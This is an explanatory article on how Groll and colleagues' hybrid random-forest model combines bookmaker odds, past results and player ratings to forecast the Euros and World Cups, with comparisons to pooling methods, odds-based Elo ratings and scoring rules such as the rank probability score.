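Brazil's chance in the 2026 forecast depended on how much weight the odds received relative to the other inputs. A forecaster could choose the weights by judgement, for example by giving equal weight to the ability estimates from odds and from past results. Since the 2018 World Cup, Andreas Groll and various co-workers have instead trained a machine-learning model on earlier tournaments to learn how to combine the inputs. They call it a hybrid model because some of its inputs are estimates from separate statistical models.

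### Two rows for every match

The model predicts how many goals a team scores in a match, so each past match gives two rows of training data, one per team. In their Euro 2020 forecast, Groll and colleagues show the rows for the first match of Euro 2004, which Portugal lost 2–1 to Greece. The table places them side by side.

| | Portugal's row | Greece's row |
|---|---|---|
| Goals scored (the outcome) | 1 | 2 |
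| Group stage | 1 | 1 |
| Past results | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Odds | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| Player ratings | 0.076 | −0.076 |
| FIFA rank | −14 | 14 |

The last four inputs are differences between the team and its opponent. Portugal ranked 20th and Greece 34th, so Portugal's entry for FIFA rank is −14, and a negative rank difference favours the team. The group-stage input is 1 for both teams in a group match and 0 in a knockout match. The model includes this input because teams may play more cautiously when a defeat would eliminate them.

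The model does not use team names as predictors, so if Germany tends to do better at tournaments than its ratings suggest, the predictions will not reflect that. Because the inputs are differences between the two teams, the model also makes the same prediction for two strong teams as for two weak ones if the gaps between them are the same.

The full data set also includes market value, population, GDP per capita, whether the team is the host or a neighbour of the host, and how well the country's clubs have done in European competitions. Other inputs describe the squad, such as the number of players who reached that season's Champions League semifinals or the largest number who play for the same club, and the coach's age and nationality. The paper puts the total at 17, although it describes 21.

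### Trees and forests

A regression tree sorts the rows into groups by asking yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and then predicts the average number of goals in each group. Groll, Ley and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of the FIFA World Cup 2018*, fitted a small example to the 256 matches of the World Cups from 2002 to 2014, which make 512 rows. The tree has only two questions:

1. Does the team rank at least 15 places above its opponent in the FIFA ranking? If so, it goes into a group of 139 rows.
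2. If not, is its title probability, according to the odds, less than 0.3 percentage points below its opponent's? If so, it joins a group of 160 rows. The other 213 rows form the last group.

The answer to the first question is no for Portugal in 2004, because its lead of 14 ranking places was just too small. Portugal was the favourite in the odds, so it would join the group of 160. A single tree gives crude forecasts, since one more place in the ranking would have put Portugal in the first group and changed its predicted goals abruptly.

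At each step, the algorithm chooses the question that makes the numbers of goals as similar as possible within the groups and as different as possible between them. Ordinary trees tend to select inputs with many possible cut-offs, because each extra cut-off is another chance to find a good split by luck. Groll and his co-workers use conditional inference trees, which avoid this bias by first testing which input has the clearest statistical association with goals and then choosing a cut-off.

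A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, typically 5,000. Each tree uses a different random sample of the rows in the training data, and each split in a tree can use only one of a few randomly drawn inputs (four for Euro 2020).

This randomness makes each tree less accurate, but it improves the forest by making the trees' errors less correlated. Averaging thousands of trees removes only 20% of a single tree's variance if the errors of any two trees have a correlation of 0.8, but 70% if the correlation is 0.3. For the same reason, averaging a hundred bookmakers who share an error is hardly better than averaging ten.

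The forest's prediction is in effect a weighted average of goals scored in past matches, with most of the weight on matches that the trees often place in the same leaf as the new one. A forest therefore cannot extrapolate. If a favourite's advantage over an outsider is larger than any in the training data, the forest predicts roughly the number of goals scored in the training matches with the largest advantages. A 48-team World Cup is more likely to produce such matches because it admits more weak teams.

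### Who sets the weight on the odds?

In a regression model, the weight on the odds would be a single number. Groll and colleagues also tested such a model for Euro 2020, a Poisson regression of the form

log(expected goals) = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in odds-based ability) + β₂ × (difference in past results) + …

They fitted it with the lasso, a penalty that shrinks the coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero. The coefficient β₁ is the same in every match, so an extra 0.1 of odds-based ability always raises expected goals by the same percentage.

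A random forest does not give the odds one fixed weight. The odds can matter a great deal when two teams have similar squads and very little when one is far ahead on everything, if past results show that pattern. A person would find it hard to choose such weights. The right weight on the odds also depends on the other inputs. For example, bookmakers already consider players' form, so player ratings and odds contain some of the same information, and a forecaster who adds the ratings should probably reduce the weight on the odds.

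Forecasters still influence the weight of the odds indirectly when they choose how many inputs to include. When each question in a tree can use only four of 17 inputs, chosen at random, the odds-based ability is available for 24% of the questions. Adding five more inputs would cut this to 18%. The remaining questions have to use other inputs, including related ones such as market value, even if the odds already contain all the useful information.

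Groll and colleagues tried two kinds of forest for Euro 2020, along with the lasso and extreme gradient boosting (xgboost), which builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. The four methods performed similarly, and they chose the conditional inference forest partly because it had worked well in earlier projects. One sentence in the paper's conclusion mistakenly attributes the forecast to xgboost, but the title probabilities quoted there come from the forest.

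### How the inputs grew

The basic design has stayed the same since 2018, but the inputs and training data have changed. Some match counts below follow from the tournament formats.

| Forecast | Training data | Odds | Other main estimates of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup 2018 | World Cups 2002–2014 (256 matches) | Title probability from one bookmaker | Past results |
| Women's World Cup 2019 | Women's World Cups 2011 and 2015 (84) | Consensus ability, 18 bookmakers | Past results |
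| Euro 2020 | Euros 2004–2016 (144) | Consensus ability, 19 bookmakers | Past results, player ratings, market value |
| World Cup 2022 | World Cups 2002–2018 (320) | Consensus ability, 28 bookmakers | Past results, market value |
| World Cup 2026 | World Cups and Euros 2006–2024 (535) | Consensus ability, 24 bookmakers | Past results, player ratings, market value |

The 2018 model was the first to use abilities estimated from past results as an input. It already used odds, but only as the difference between two teams' title probabilities at the German agency ODDSET. Title probabilities also depend on the draw, and differences between them are a poor measure of the gap between two teams. In 2018, Germany had a title probability of 15.0% and Spain 11.8%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. In 2002, Denmark had 1.2% and Senegal 0.6%, a difference of 0.6 points, although Denmark was twice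 as likely to win the title. Germany's lead was therefore about five times as large as Denmark's in the model's input, although Denmark's was more than twice as large on the log-odds scale.

The model for the 2019 Women's World Cup replaced the title probabilities with consensus abilities, which solve both problems. In *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the FIFA Women's World Cup 2019*, Groll, Ley and colleagues (2019) had much less data than in the men's game. They found odds for 2011 only from ODDSET and for 2015 from only three bookmakers, whose odds on Thailand ranged from 401 to 5001. The typical bookmaker margin in 2019 was 24.8%, compared with about 15% for men's tournaments. The best half-life for past matches was 500 days instead of three years.

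The Euro 2020 model added the plus-minus player ratings and the number of leading players missing from the squad. The University of Innsbruck's description of the 2022 model does not list player ratings, but they are among the four main inputs to the 2026 model. That model also uses FIFA and Elo ratings, Champions League players and GDP per capita. Some of these data arrive late. Shortly before the tournament, Zeileis told the University of Innsbruck that the final squads of all 48 teams had been known for only a few days.

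### Which inputs matter most?

Groll and his co-workers measure the importance of an input by shuffling its values. Each tree leaves out some training rows, which can be used to test it. They record the tree's error on these rows, shuffle one column at random, and record the error again. After the shuffle, Portugal's lead over Greece in the odds might be in the row for a match from 2016. The more the error increases, averaged over all the trees, the more important the input.

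For Euro 2020, market value was the most important input and the consensus ability was second. The number of players in the Champions League semifinals, the plus-minus ratings and the results of the country's clubs in Europe also seemed to matter more than the FIFA ranking. GDP and the abilities estimated from past results also contributed.

The order was very different in the earlier models. Abilities from past results were by far the most important input both in 2018 and for the 2019 Women's World Cup, where the consensus abilities scored only slightly higher than the FIFA ranking. The 2021 model had more inputs that contain similar information, which lowers the score of each one, so the lower score for past results does not mean they had lost most of their value.

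As an extreme case, suppose a model predicts goals from a single, perfect measure of team strength. If the forecaster adds an exact copy and the model averages the two, its forecasts stay the same. But when the forecaster shuffles one copy, the other still has the correct value, so each prediction moves only half as far and the squared error rises by only a quarter as much. Each copy therefore has a quarter of the original importance, and the two importances add up to only half of it.

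The real inputs are nearly copies of one another. For Euro 2020, the ranking of the teams by odds had a correlation of 0.94 with the rankings by past results and by player ratings. In the 2018 model, the number of Champions League players was among the four most important inputs until Groll and colleagues added team abilities based on past results. It then fell to sixth, according to Groll's later slides, although neither the players nor the matches had changed.

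Shuffling also creates impossible matches, such as one where a team has a huge lead in market value but a large deficit in the odds. The training data contain nothing like this, so the model's predictions for such matches are close to guesswork, and part of the measured importance comes from those predictions.

The importance scores also describe the forest as a whole, so they cannot explain the forecast for a particular team. The Euro 2020 model gave Belgium an 8.3% chance of the title, while the bookmaker consensus was 12.1%. Belgium ranked first on past results and in the FIFA ranking, so those inputs are unlikely to be the reason for its lower forecast. Its players ranked only fifth by plus-minus rating, which may have contributed, but the scores cannot confirm this. They also cannot show whether the odds improve the forecasts. Testing that requires fitting the model with and without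 the odds and comparing the results on new matches.

### Learning from 144 matches

The random forest for Euro 2020 learned from 144 matches, which gave 288 rows, one per team per match. That is very little data for predicting something as random as goals. If teams score 1.24 goals on average, the average of a group of 50 rows has a standard error of about 0.16 goals, or 13%, which is enough to hide small differences between teams.

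Most inputs stay the same throughout a tournament, and the four tournaments had only 72 teams, counting a country again each time it qualified. Greece's six matches on the way to its improbable 2004 title account for 12 of the 288 rows. If Greece had gone out in the group stage, the forest might have learned somewhat different weights.

The main reason for using abilities as inputs is that the forest does not have to learn how good each team is from 144 matches, only how to combine a few good estimates. The estimate from past results summarises almost 7,000 internationals, and the player ratings summarise tens of thousands of club matches. The small sample matters more for the minor inputs. For example, only six teams were hosts at these four tournaments, which is hardly enough to measure home advantage.

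The lack of data hurt xgboost most. It has several settings to tune, and Groll and colleagues found the results unstable. They tested the methods by leaving out one tournament at a time, which reduced the training data to between 93 and 113 matches. They expect xgboost to do better with more data.

The quality of the data also varies, since the odds for Euro 2004 came from a single bookmaker. If such odds are less accurate than a consensus, the forest may give odds too little weight, but the effect is probably small because averaging odds across bookmakers improves accuracy so little.

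The 2026 model combines World Cups and Euros, which gives it 535 matches, almost four times as many as the Euro 2020 model. Starting in 2006 also leaves out Euro 2004, which had only one set of odds and approximate market values. The disadvantage of combining them is that the forest applies the same rules to two competitions that may differ. A lead in market value between two European teams may not mean the same as a lead over a team whose players mostly play in Asia or Africa.

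More training matches do not help when conditions change. Euro 2020 took place during the pandemic, with few spectators and with matches spread across Europe. The forecasters expected home advantage to be much weaker than in the training data, so they entered every team as if it were neither a host nor a neighbour. They also multiplied the player counts by 23/26 because squads had grown from 23 to 26 players. In 2022, the World Cup interrupted the European club season, and the University of Innsbruck warned that having many players in European competitions might be a handicap that year. The forest had been trained on earlier World Cups, which were played after the season and in which having many such players was a sign of strength.

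### From expected goals to a champion

The forest predicts an average number of goals for each team, such as 2.3 and 1.1 in an example from Groll and colleagues. Actual scores are whole numbers, so the simulation draws each team's goals from a Poisson distribution with the predicted average. In this example, the stronger team wins 64.3% of matches in normal time, draws 18.9% and loses 16.9%.

The simulation draws the two teams' scores independently. Real scores could be linked, for example because an early goal forces the other team to attack. But when Groll and other colleagues included a parameter for such a link in a model fitted to Euro data, the fitting procedure never used it. Information about both teams already accounted for the relationship between their scores.

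The simulation awards group-stage points from the sampled scores. For Euro 2020, it separated teams level on points by goal difference, then by goals scored, and then by the results of the matches between them. Because every match has a score, the hybrid model does not need the fictitious matches that the inverse simulation uses to break ties.

A knockout match needs a winner. If normal time ends level, the simulation draws a second score for extra time. Extra time lasts 30 minutes instead of 90, so it uses a third of the expected goals, here 0.77 and 0.37. The stronger team wins extra time in 41.9% of cases and loses it in 16.2%, and the other 41.9% go to penalties, which the simulation decides by a coin flip. The stronger team's overall chance of getting through is therefore

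64.3% + 18.9% × (41.9% + 41.9%/2) = 76.1%

A coin flip immediately after normal time would give 73.7%. The 2.4-percentage-point difference is small in one match but adds up over several rounds.

The simulation continues until one team is left, and then starts again from the first group match. Zeileis and his co-workers calculated expected goals for all 1,128 possible pairings of the 48 teams in 2026. Each run had 104 matches, so 100,000 runs required more than ten million simulated matches.

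Picking the likelier winner of each match can give the wrong favourite, though it is much quicker than simulating the tournament many times. In 2018, Spain won slightly more simulated tournaments than Germany. But when Groll and colleagues filled in the most likely group tables and then advanced the favourite in each knockout match, Germany won the title. That exact course of the tournament had a probability of about 1 in 6.5 million. Both teams were likely to get out of their groups, but Germany was more likely to meet a strong opponent in the round of 16, possibly Brazil. Germany reached the quarterfinals in only 58.0% of simulations, compared with 73.1% for Spain. A single bracket doesn't show this risk because Germany is the favourite in each of its matches.

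### 48 teams and 495 combinations

At the World Cups from 1998 to 2022, the top two teams in each of eight groups advanced, and the bracket fixed in advance which group each group winner's next opponent would come from. The 2026 tournament had twelve groups. According to FIFA, the group stage grew from 48 matches to 72, and it eliminated only 16 teams. The eight best third-placed teams joined the twelve winners and twelve runners-up in a new round of 32.

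The simulation has to finish all twelve groups before it can set up this round. It then ranks the third-placed teams, selects the best eight and looks up their opponents in a table with one row for each of the 495 possible combinations of eight groups. For a Euro with 24 teams, where four of the six third-placed teams advance, there are only 15 combinations.

A change in one group can therefore affect teams in others. In the tournament, third-placed teams advanced from groups B, D, E, F, I, J, K and L. Mexico, the winner of Group A, played Ecuador from Group E, and the United States played Bosnia and Herzegovina from Group B. If Group C's third-placed team had advanced instead of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico would have played the Group C team and the United States would have played Ecuador, even with the same results in groups A and E.

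The format also gives some group winners harder opponents than others. *A Four-Section Bracket for the 48-team World Cup* (2026) points out that eight of them play a third-placed team, while the other four play a runner-up, which is usually stronger. Teams from the same group can also meet again as early as the round of 16. The simulation accounts for all of this, so two equally strong teams can have different title chances before the first match.

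The extra round reduces the favourites' chances, but less than another match against a leading team would. If a favourite has a 90% chance of beating a third-placed team, the extra round lowers its chance of winning the title from 20% to 18%. For weaker teams, the new format mainly makes it easier to get through the group stage. According to Zeileis, the United States had a 78% chance of reaching the round of 32 but only a 1% chance of winning the title.

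The tie-break rules also changed. ABC News' *What to know about World Cup tiebreakers and how teams can advance* notes that head-to-head results took priority over goal difference for the first time at a World Cup. Goal difference now separates teams in the same group only if those results leave them level. Third-placed teams from different groups have not played each other, so MLS, the North American league, lists goal difference as their first tie-break after points, followed by goals scored, yellow and red cards, and the FIFA ranking. A simulation that produces only scores has to skip the card criterion or settle it at random.

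The hybrid model also has no input for how much a match matters. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, simulated the group stages of the World Cups from 2010 to 2022. They call a team indifferent if its chance of advancing would change by at most 2 percentage points whether it won or lost instead of drawing 0–0. At least one team was indifferent in 48% of last-round group matches. Such teams often rest their best players. France and Norway had both qualified before their last group match in 2026, and Norway made ten changes and left its star striker Erling Haaland on the bench.

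The model's inputs describe the whole squad and do not change between a team's first and third group matches, so the model predicts the same number of goals for Norway's reserves as for its best team. The new format may have worsened this problem. Csató and Gyimesi cite a simulation by Medina in which the number of uncompetitive final group matches nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026, mainly because of the head-to-head rule and the places for third-placed teams. The resulting errors mostly affect who finishes first, second or third in a group, and therefore which opponents those teams meet in the round of 32.

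## Other ways to combine odds with a model

The random forest combines the odds with other evidence before the simulation starts. A forecaster can also wait until after the simulation, then average each team's title probability from the model with the one from the bookmakers.

### Averaging two finished forecasts

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w × p(model) + (1 − w) × p(market)

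The weight w on the model lies between 0 and 1. Before Euro 2020, Belgium's chance of winning the title was 8.3% in the hybrid model of Groll and colleagues and 12.1% in the bookmaker consensus. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 10.2%, and a weight of 0.3 on the model gives 11.0%.

Log-odds pooling applies the same weights to the log-odds, much as the bookmaker consensus averages log-odds across firms. Belgium's log-odds were −2.40 in the model and −1.98 in the consensus. Their mean is −2.19, which corresponds to a probability of 10.0%. The pooled probabilities of all 24 teams add up to about 99%, and rescaling them to 100% puts Belgium at 10.1%, almost the same as with linear pooling.

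The choice of scale matters more for outsiders. Ukraine's title probability was 0.3% in the model and 1.0% in the consensus, which gives 0.65% with linear pooling and 0.55% with log-odds pooling. If a team wins none of the simulated tournaments, its log-odds in the model are minus infinity, so log-odds pooling gives it a probability of zero whatever the bookmakers' odds.

Apart from any rescaling, both kinds of average lie between the two original figures. The average is too low if the model and the market favour a team for unrelated reasons, because the combined evidence then justifies a higher probability than either source alone. A regression can allow for this by estimating a separate weight for each source's log-odds, without requiring the weights to add up to 1.

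The hybrid model's forecast for Belgium and the bookmaker consensus share much of their evidence, because the model already uses the odds as an input. Averaging the two counts the odds twice. If the odds accounted for 30% of the model's figure, an equally weighted average would raise their share to 65%.

Averaged title probabilities also do not come from simulating matches, so Belgium's 10.2% chance of winning the title comes with no estimate of its chance of beating Denmark. A forecaster who wants match probabilities has to average either the match probabilities themselves or the teams' abilities, and then simulate the tournament again.

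### Estimating the weight

One way to estimate w is to find the value that would have given the highest probability to the winners of all past tournaments. The forecaster multiplies those teams' pooled probabilities for each possible w, then picks the w with the largest product.

The winner of a single tournament provides very little information about w. Italy won Euro 2020 with a title probability of 7.9% in the hybrid model and 7.5% in the consensus, so its win was only 1.05 times as likely under the model as under the consensus. A Danish win would have been 1.6 times as likely under the model.

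Such evidence accumulates slowly. If the model and the bookmakers always disagreed as much as they did in 2021, a rough calculation from the two lists for all 24 teams gives the estimate of w a standard error of about 1.1 after a dozen tournaments, although w can only lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,400 tournaments.

Single matches provide far more data. For forecasts of Premier League scorelines, Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020) recommend an encompassing regression, which uses two forecasts at once to explain the results. A forecast with a coefficient close to zero adds nothing to the other. They compared predictions of exact scores with probabilities from bookmakers, tipsters and a statistical model, and found that each type of forecast generally adds information to the other.

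A model weight estimated this way would probably be too high for a World Cup, because a model based on results has much more recent data on clubs than on national teams.

### Odds in a goal regression

The forecaster can also put the odds into the model as one variable among several. For Euro 2012, Groll and Abedieh (2012), in *Spain retains its title and sets a new record*, fitted a Poisson regression to the 62 matches of Euro 2004 and Euro 2008. In simplified form, it is

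log(expected goals) = β₀ + β₁ × (title odds) + β₂ × (market value) + … + team effect

The full list of variables described both the team and its opponent. The lasso and a stepwise search then selected which variables to keep. The team effect allowed a team to score more or fewer goals than its variables predicted.

The regression used ODDSET's title odds in decimal form, which gives too much weight to differences between long odds. A change from 45 to 60 affects the prediction 30 times as much as a change from 4.5 to 5.0, although the break-even probability changes by only about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for the change from 4.5 to 5.0.

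Groll and Abedieh also wanted to find out which team characteristics the odds already reflect, so they ran the selection three times:

1. With all variables available, the procedures chose either the odds alone or the odds and both teams' "fairness", a score based on yellow and red cards.
2. Without the odds, fairness remained, and some versions added market value, population, average age, the opponent's UEFA points (a measure of how well its country's clubs do in Europe) or the largest number of players from one club.
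3. Without the odds and fairness, every version chose market value, and some added the last two of those variables.

The variables that enter the model when the odds are removed probably contain some of the same information as the odds. Market value is the clearest case. Its correlation with the odds was −0.74, which is negative because expensive squads tend to have short odds. The correlation was −0.61 for UEFA points and −0.52 for FIFA points. Bookmakers may look up market values, or they may judge the players directly and reach similar conclusions.

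Fairness seemed to add information to the odds, but nobody knows before the tournament how many cards a team will get. Poor fairness may also be partly a result of playing badly, if teams commit more fouls when they are losing.

Groll and Abedieh left the odds out of their final forecast for Euro 2012, even though the odds had been the strongest variable. They argued that odds cannot contain all the relevant information, and that a method based only on odds would hardly ever predict a surprise. The second reason is weak, because odds give underdogs a chance and a simulation turns that chance into occasional surprises. Instead of simulating matches, they predicted a single score for each one, which tends to favour the stronger team whatever the model's inputs are.

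Groll and Abedieh repeated the analysis with Euro 2012 included, for a total of 93 matches. Every procedure again selected the odds when they were available. But none of them still selected the largest number of players from one club, which had surprisingly appeared to reduce a team's goals. The final model without odds used only the two teams' market values. The team effects, which had given the Netherlands about 17% more goals than its variables predicted, shrank almost to zero. Adding one tournament changed most of the model, so its coefficients are an unreliable guide to how much weight to give the odds.

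### Odds inside a Bayesian goal model

Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, average expected goals instead of probabilities:

expected goals = p × (goals expected from past results) + (1 − p) × (goals expected from odds)

If past results suggest 1.8 goals for a team and the odds suggest 1.4, a weight p of 0.5 gives 1.6.

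The estimate from past results depends on the team's attack, the opponent's defence and home advantage. The other estimate is the pair of Poisson averages that reproduces the probabilities implied by the match odds. For the 2018 World Cup final, this would reverse the earlier calculation and turn the three match probabilities back into 1.60 goals for France and 0.95 for Croatia. The averages have to match the probabilities of a win and a defeat separately. The paper's printed equations match only the probabilities of defeat and "win or draw", which always sum to one, so the second equation adds nothing to the first and the two averages cannot be determined.

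The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and narrows that range using the data. It treats the odds of seven bookmakers as noisy readings of a single market estimate. It also gives each team in each match its own weight p.

Egidi and colleagues fitted the model to nine seasons of the top English, German, Italian and Spanish leagues. In the German league, odds and past results appeared to contribute similar amounts of information, but the estimated weights were very uncertain because a team's goals in one match provide almost no evidence about the right weight for that match. If the prior for the weights was centred on one half, the estimates would stay near one half even if one source was much better than the other.

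In the tenth season, held back for testing, the combined model gave the actual results a slightly lower average probability than the odds did after Shin's correction. The model averaged 43.5% in England and 45.5% in Spain, compared with 45.2% and 45.8% for the odds.

The method needs match odds, which are not yet available for the knockout rounds when a forecaster predicts the title. The forecaster could instead estimate the expected goals for those matches from the consensus abilities.

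### Ratings updated from odds

Past match odds can also produce a team rating, which then covers future matches that have no odds yet. Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, changed one part of the Elo formula. Their version replaces the actual result (1, 0.5 or 0) with

probability of a win + 0.5 × probability of a draw

where both probabilities come from the odds before the match. The final score never enters the rating.

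If two teams are both rated 1,000 and home advantage is worth 80 points, the home team's expected result is 0.613. If the odds imply a 55% chance of a home win and a 25% chance of a draw, the expected result based on the odds is 0.675. The home team then gains 175 × (0.675 − 0.613), or about 11 points, even if it loses 3–0. In the best version of ordinary Elo, it would gain about 5 points for a win and lose about 9 for a defeat.

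The adjustment factor of 175 is more than ten times the 14 that worked best for results. A rating should react only slightly to a single result, which is largely luck, but it can follow odds closely because they are much less noisy.

Wunderlich and Memmert used nearly 15,000 club matches from 2007 to 2017 and tested the forecasts on the last five seasons. They measured error with base-2 log-loss, where lower is better.

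| Forecast | Error | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the match itself | 1.380 | 38.4% |
| Elo updated from earlier odds | 1.391 | 38.1% |
| Elo updated from goals | 1.401 | 37.9% |
| Elo updated from results | 1.403 | 37.8% |

The new odds-based rating closed about half the gap between ordinary Elo and the odds. The adjustment factors were chosen using these same results, which could make the ratings look better than they are, but with factors as different as 30 and 400, the odds-based rating still clearly beat the goals-based one. It did worse than the current odds because it misses the result of a team's last match and any news since.

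The German club Borussia Dortmund shows how the ratings differ. When it was last in its league in February 2015, its results-based rating had fallen by almost 100 points, but its odds-based rating had hardly changed. Dortmund recovered and finished second the next season. Wunderlich and Memmert chose this example to illustrate the method, so it does not test the method.

The approach could suit national teams, which play few matches, because odds provide more information per match. However, Wunderlich and Memmert point out that national teams rarely play opponents from other continents, which makes it hard to put all the ratings on one scale. Odds on friendlies may also reflect an experimental line-up more than the team's full strength.

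### Opta's mix of odds and rankings

Opta, a sports data brand owned by Stats Perform, probably publishes the best-known forecast that uses odds. According to SPORTbible (2026), the "Opta supercomputer" uses betting odds and the Opta Power Rankings to estimate the chances of a win, draw and defeat in each match, then simulates the tournament thousands of times.

Stats Perform's *Opta Predictions* describes the Power Rankings as a 0-to-100 scale covering more than 13,000 domestic teams. The rankings take into account recent results, the opponents and the strength of the competition.

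Stats Perform says much less about the odds. Its *Enhance Your In-Game Coverage and Digital Engagement With Opta Predictions* mentions "implicit signals" that account for the "wisdom of the crowd" behind betting markets, but gives no formula or weights. It also does not explain whether the signals come from title odds or match odds, or how the model handles possible later matches that have no odds. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the forecast or work out how much of it comes from the market.

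TeamRankings tested its rating system on more than 2,000 matches from 22 major tournaments, adjusted it for squad changes, and calibrated it against betting odds. Calibration can bring a model's forecasts closer to the market's overall without copying the odds on any particular team.

### Leaving the odds out

Some forecasters do not use odds at all. Silver Bulletin's PELE ratings, described in *How we calculate our PELE ratings*, combine the results of almost 50,000 international matches with players' market values and ages and each country's GDP, region and football history. The article mentions odds only as a comparison, reporting that the player data bring the ratings closer to them.

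The main reason to leave odds out of a model is to keep it independent of the market, so that each can be checked against the other. The University of Salford's *The Science behind the Sports Analytics Machine* calls the betting market the toughest test of a prediction model. That test would mean little if part of the model's forecast came from the odds.

If a model without odds gives a team a 4% chance and the market gives it 9%, an equal average gives 6.5%. Someone who sees only the 6.5% and the 9% cannot tell that the two original forecasts differ by a factor of more than two. Agreement with the market is equally hard to interpret. Opta's 16.1% for Spain in 2026 was close to the betting markets' figures, but that is weak evidence for either because Opta uses odds. The same applies to Groll and colleagues' Euro 2020 forecast, which they describe as mostly in line with the bookmakers' probabilities.

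A bettor has a similar reason to build a model without odds. Averaging the model's forecast with the market's never changes which bets look underpriced, because it shrinks every disagreement by the same proportion. It does leave fewer bets that look profitable after the bookmaker's margin, which is useful if the model tends to be overconfident. But the bettor needs the model's own forecast to judge whether it contains information missing from the odds.

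Leaving out the odds does not make a model fully independent of the market, since bookmakers can use the same data. The odds also influence a model if the modeller keeps only the changes that bring its forecasts closer to them. Forecasters can publish two versions, one with odds and one without, so that they don't have to choose between accuracy and independence.

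## Does combining beat odds alone? Evidence from single matches

A forecaster who publishes forecasts with and without odds can check which are more accurate. Tournaments produce too few winners for this comparison, but a 24-team Euro has 51 matches and the 2026 World Cup had 104, so researchers test match probabilities first.

### Scoring a match forecast

The 2014 World Cup final between Germany and Argentina shows how the main measures work. In *Analysis of the predictive qualities of betting odds and FIFA World Ranking*, Wunderlich and Memmert (2016) convert odds from the betting exchange Betfair into probabilities of 41.9% for a German win, 29.5% for a draw and 28.6% for an Argentine win. The score was 0–0 after normal time, so the match counts as a draw, although Germany won in extra time.

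The rank probability score (RPS) compares two cumulative probabilities with what happened:

RPS = ½ × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₁ + p₂ − o₁ − o₂)²]

Here p₁ is the forecast probability that the first team wins and p₂ the probability of a draw. The values o₁ and o₂ are 1 if that result occurred and 0 if not. Germany's chance of winning was 0.419 and its chance of winning or drawing was 0.714. With a draw, the correct values are 0 and 1, so the score is

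½ × [(0.419 − 0)² + (0.714 − 1)²] = 0.129

The forecast would have scored 0.210 if Germany had won and 0.342 if Argentina had won. Lower scores are better, so the penalty is largest when the result is furthest from the one given the highest probability.

Average scores fall in a narrow range. If a quarter of matches end in a draw, a forecaster who knows nothing about the teams and always gives 37.5% to a win, 25% to a draw and 37.5% to a loss scores about 0.234. Good forecasts of tournament matches score around 0.19 to 0.21, so a difference of 0.01 is substantial.

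The likelihood is the forecast probability of the actual result, here 29.5%. Andreas Groll and his co-workers average it over all matches, and a higher average is better. The classification rate is the share of matches in which the result with the highest forecast probability occurred. The forecast for the 2014 final counts as wrong because a German win was the most likely result.

The classification rate is a poor measure because it ignores how confident the forecast was. A forecaster who gives the favourite 42% gets the same score as one who gives it 90%. A draw is rarely the most likely result, so almost every draw counts as an error for every forecaster. Groll and colleagues point out that the classification rate is not a proper scoring rule, a measure on which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honest probabilities.

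The average likelihood has the same flaw. Suppose the true chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. An honest forecast has an expected likelihood of 37.5%, but one that gives the favourite a 100% chance gets 50%. The RPS gives the exaggerated forecast a worse expected score, 0.375 against 0.219 for the honest one, so it is the most useful of the three measures in Groll's comparisons. Log-loss also avoids the problem, because it takes the logarithm of each probability before averaging.

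### Odds against ratings

The first comparison for a whole tournament came from Euro 2008. Leitner and colleagues simulated the tournament from the Elo and FIFA ratings, and used the inverse simulation to get team abilities from bookmakers' title odds, so that all three methods could produce the same kinds of forecast. The bookmaker consensus did better than either rating.

This comparison supports using odds, but it does not test combining them with ratings. Wunderlich and Memmert add that it used the ratings only to classify teams and did not examine match probabilities derived from the FIFA ranking.

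Euro 2008 had only 31 matches, and reasonable methods agree on the favourite in most of them. Suppose two methods name different favourites in six matches and one method is right in five of them. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time.

Wunderlich and Memmert used 183 matches from the World Cups of 2006, 2010 and 2014. For each result they took the Betfair odds at which customers had bet the most money. They converted the FIFA ranking into match probabilities by splitting an expected total number of goals between the two teams:

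favourite's share of goals = α × favourite's points / (α × favourite's points + outsider's points)

Before the 2010 final, Spain had 1,565 points and the Netherlands 1,231. With α = 1.382 and a total of 2.25 goals (the average at the previous World Cup), Spain is expected to score 1.43 goals and the Netherlands 0.82. A Poisson model then gives Spain a 51.5% chance of winning in normal time.

The next table converts their log-likelihoods into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each method gave to the actual result. The last column shows a forecast that treats all teams as equal.

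| World Cup | Matches | Betfair odds | FIFA ranking | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 55 | 44.4% | 33.1% | 33.7% |
| 2010 | 64 | 37.2% | 36.7% | 33.5% |
| 2014 | 64 | 37.1% | 38.9% | 33.7% |

In 2006, the FIFA ranking predicted no better than a forecast made with no information, while bookmaker odds did very well. FIFA then changed its ranking formula, and in 2014 the ranking predicted better than the odds. Wunderlich and Memmert had expected the odds to do better, and they are reluctant to conclude that the ranking is better in general.

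They report that the ranking's lead is statistically significant for 2014 alone and for 2010 and 2014 combined. But they use a likelihood ratio test, which normally applies when one model is a special case of the other. That isn't true here, so the evidence is probably weaker than the test result would normally indicate.

The ranking forecast also depended on the odds. Wunderlich and Memmert chose α for each tournament so that the average gap between favourites and outsiders in the group stage was the same as in the odds. The forecast was therefore a simple combination in which the ranking determined which team was stronger and the odds determined how one-sided the matches were overall. Its success in 2014 suggests that past results can add something to odds, although 64 matches are too few to be sure.

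### The hybrid model against match odds

For their Euro 2020 forecast, Groll and colleagues tested their models on the 144 matches of the four Euros from 2004 to 2016. They predicted each tournament with models trained on the other three and used match odds as the benchmark. All four models included the consensus abilities from title odds.

| Forecast | RPS | Average likelihood | Correct results |
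|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional inference forest (chosen) | 0.213 | 38.2% | 70 |
| Ordinary random forest | 0.216 | 37.2% | 66 |
| xgboost | 0.217 | 38.0% | 70 |
| Lasso regression | 0.210 | 37.9% | 66 |
| Match odds | 0.203 | 40.0% | 71 |

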